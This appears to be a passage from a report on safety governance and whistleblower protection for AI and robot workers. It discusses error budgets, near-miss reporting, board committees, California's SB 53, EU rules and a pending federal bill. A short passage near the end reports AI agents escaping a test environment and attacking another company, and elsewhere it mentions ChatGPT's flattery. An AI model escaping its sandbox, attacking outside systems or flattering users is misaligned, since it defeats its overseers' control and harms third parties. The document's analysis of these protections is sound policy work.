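A budget for near misses would give earlier warning. If the robots almost hit someone 100 times for each serious injury, the same limit allows 12 near misses in 30 days, and the company would halt releases at the thirteenth. The company would rarely misjudge a fleet that was clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A fleet that averaged 6 near misses a month would exceed the limit in about 1% of months, and one that averaged 24 would stay within it in about 0.5%. A fleet that averaged exactly 12 would exceed it in about 42%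 of months, so the company should set the limit somewhat above the rate it expects but below the rate it considers unacceptable.

However, an unreported near miss would not count against the budget, so the scheme would reward underreporting unless the robots' own sensors counted near misses. The scheme also assumes a ratio of near misses to injuries, which a software update could change.

Even a well-measured budget would permit some harm. When a website fails, its users lose a few minutes and the company loses money too, but a visitor whom a robot injures had no say in how much harm the budget allowed. Kroll and colleagues point out that reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid defined losses entirely. They also argue that a company can bind itself to a limit when it has a long-term interest in doing so, as it does in avoiding outages.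 Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation.

Budgets therefore suit frequent, minor faults that are noticed quickly, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. For injuries, a budget is suitable only as an extra alarm, and the company must still fix every known cause. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the allowance would have to be zero, and before testing, the company would need to write down which result would stop the release.

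### Reports of near misses

The best-known system for reporting near misses is in American aviation. Pilots and controllers can send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalize an accidental violation that someone reported promptly, so people have a reason to report.

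A robot company could copy part of this by sending reports to someone outside the product team and promising not to discipline people for honest mistakes. It would also need to classify the reports independently, because product managers could otherwise label near misses "expected behaviour" and keep them out of the count even when every one is reported. Managers can also undermine the system by treating a low count as an achievement, since the easiest way to lower it is to discourage people from reporting.

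Kroll and colleagues also recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. The exercise takes an afternoon and lets people raise doubts that might otherwise sound disloyal, but someone still has to investigate those doubts.

### Safety committees on the board

Directors can overrule a chief executive, which almost nobody else in a company can do. But they usually learn about problems from the executives they supervise, as OpenAI's directors did.

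Silicon Valley Bank is a clear example of how a warning can disappear before it reaches the board. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department then changed core assumptions in its model. A board that saw only the revised model would have had little reason to worry. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

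Boeing's directors created a safety committee in 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts securing it. A committee that meets a few times a year can ask how the company tracks missing parts, but it can't inspect every aircraft. It needs to hear directly from safety staff, without executives in the room, and to see the original test results as well as a summary.

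### "Culture is not an operating system"

A company can have all these arrangements on paper and still ignore its safety staff. Kroll and colleagues, borrowing a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install like an operating system. In their account, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate. It may allow a junior pilot to take over from a senior one in an emergency, but the pilot still has to act.

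An organisation can keep safety objections from being overruled by agreeing beforehand to treat certain kinds of concern as decisive, instead of arguing about them afresh each time. This agreement to act goes further than permission to raise concerns. A company that encourages everyone to speak up but has never postponed a launch has given only that permission.

Appointing an official critic can fail to protect a safety objection. In experiments on group decisions, a person told to play devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues knew the dissent was not genuine. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. A company can also end up producing expensive documentation just to look careful.

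The warning rests mainly on studies of accidents, which rarely include companies that had the same committees and reports and avoided disaster. It is therefore easier to show that safety arrangements can fail than to estimate how often they work. Even before a company's culture is right, a written launch limit can help to change habits, because employees see managers put safety first whenever they obey it even though it hurts the business. Executives can withdraw a rule they made themselves, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but an outside law is harder to withdraw.

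### California's Labor Code

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation. They may report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to correct it. The text on the legal reference site FindLaw extends this protection to people whose job includes making such reports, so a company can't argue that a head of safety was only doing routine work. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an illegal activity. However, it does not override company rules that protect trade secrets. This exception could matter to AI companies because tests of an unreleased product may include trade secrets.

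The largest gap in the law concerns dangers that are legal. Employers have a duty to keep workplaces safe, so an engineer who warns that a robot could injure colleagues can usually cite a law. But if the danger is to future customers and no regulation limits how hard the robot can strike, the engineer may have no law to cite.

Section 98.6 of California's Labor Code protects employees who exercise their rights under the code, for instance by complaining about working conditions. The California Legislature's *CA SB497* added to it a presumption that punishment within 90 days of a protected complaint is retaliation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) places the presumption in section 98.6 and in the state's equal pay law. Section 1102.5 contains no such rule, though some law firms attribute the presumption to it as well. Their error may matter little, because section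 98.6 refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5. Gruendel relies on both sections in his case against Figure.

A 90-day presumption of retaliation protects employees most against an employer who fires them in anger soon after a complaint. If the employer waits until day 91, the presumption no longer applies, and the employee has to show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal.

### SB 53

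California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Other companies have probably joined them since.

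SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act, as published by FindLaw, defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

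- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An engineer's warning that 49 people could die would fall below the threshold. The disputes over Grok's sexual images, ChatGPT's flattery and Meta's romantic chatbots would not have qualified however many people they affected, because none involved these three dangers. Critics in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also call the definition of a protected employee too narrow. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traced this definition to late amendments to the bill.

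A more useful part of SB 53 may be its requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because breaking the framework is now illegal, any employee who reports a breach can rely on section 1102.5, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Suppose a company's framework requires a test for biological risks before each launch, and managers skip it to meet a date. A tester who reports them needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the company broke its framework, not that the model could kill 50 people. The law thus gives legal force to a company's written safety rules, but not to its written values, though it may also encourage companies to write vaguer rules.

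Large developers must also let the protected safety employees report concerns anonymously. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Directors therefore do not depend entirely on what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

An employee who sues must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Judges can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes' revenue for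 a company that earns $500 million a year, but damages in a successful lawsuit could cost the company much more.

### Europe's rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the Union's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive protects a wider range of people than California's law, because it covers self-employed people, contractors, trainees and job applicants who learn of a breach through work. It also covers reports of violations of EU product-safety law, which is relevant to robots. But it protects only those who report a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one, so a worker who reports a danger that EU law does not address may be unprotected.

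Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories whose models could pose risks to society as a whole to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It also lists anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and no retaliation against workers who take evidence of such risks to the authorities.

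These examples come closer to measuring enacted values than anything in California's law. The surveys resemble those researchers use to study safety climate, and could show that staff do not believe the company's slogans. But companies can easily turn such measures into the sort of ritual Kroll and colleagues describe. A company can survey its staff every year, publish its whistleblower policy and still reward whoever ships first. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

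### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). As of June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no further action. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill.

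The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or someone at the company with power to act. A worker who wins would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay and compensation. Companies could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration first.

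That last provision responds to a real practice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They campaign for stronger protection and consider Grassley's bill the best proposal so far, because it covers dangers that are not illegal.

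The law's wording protects a worker who reports a failure to respond to a danger, so a company might argue that an engineer's first warning isn't covered because the company hadn't yet failed to respond. A court could reject this argument as defeating the law's purpose, but Congress could prevent it by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the protections had their best chance of a vote as part of that bill. They also found some whistleblower protection in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three other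 AI bills had no timetable for a vote.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. House members from both parties have proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could suspend parts of SB 53.

### A robot engineer, a model tester and a contractor

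The table shows how these rules would apply to three people who each discover a danger at work, if they worked in the EU (for the European rules) or in California (for the Californian rules).

| Rule | Robot safety engineer | Model tester | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Yes, if the danger appears to break a law | Yes, if the danger appears to break a law | No |
| Section 98.6 | Yes, for complaints about working conditions | Yes, for complaints about working conditions | No |
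| SB 53, catastrophic risks | Almost certainly not | Yes, for safety staff at a frontier developer | No |
| EU directive | Yes, for a breach of EU law it covers | Yes, for a breach of EU law it covers | Yes, for a breach of EU law it covers |
| Federal bill (not law) | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the robot engineer measures a blow that could fracture a skull. In California, the engineer is in a strong position while the robot works beside other employees, but a much weaker one once it is ready to ship to people's homes. SB 53 won't help, because most robot makers have not trained a model large enough for the law to cover, and one fractured skull is far below its threshold for harm. The federal bill explicitly mentions embodied robots, but it excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A manufacturer might claim that exception if household robots became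 common.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a tester who noticed before July 2026 that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment and attack another company. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected the tester for giving a warning. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight as a danger, but the tester would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few people could estimate that from a test log. The tester would have been better protected if the company had also broken its published framework.

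A contractor might do the same work with less protection. AI companies often hire outsiders for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). According to Borkenheim's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, California's Supreme Court has confirmed that the Labor Code's whistleblower rules protect only employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. An evaluator hired for three months probably could not. The company also doesn't need to dismiss such an evaluator, because it can wait for the contract to end and hire someone else. Even the federal bill, which prohibits discrimination in the terms of a contractor's work, does not specifically mention refusing to renew the contract.
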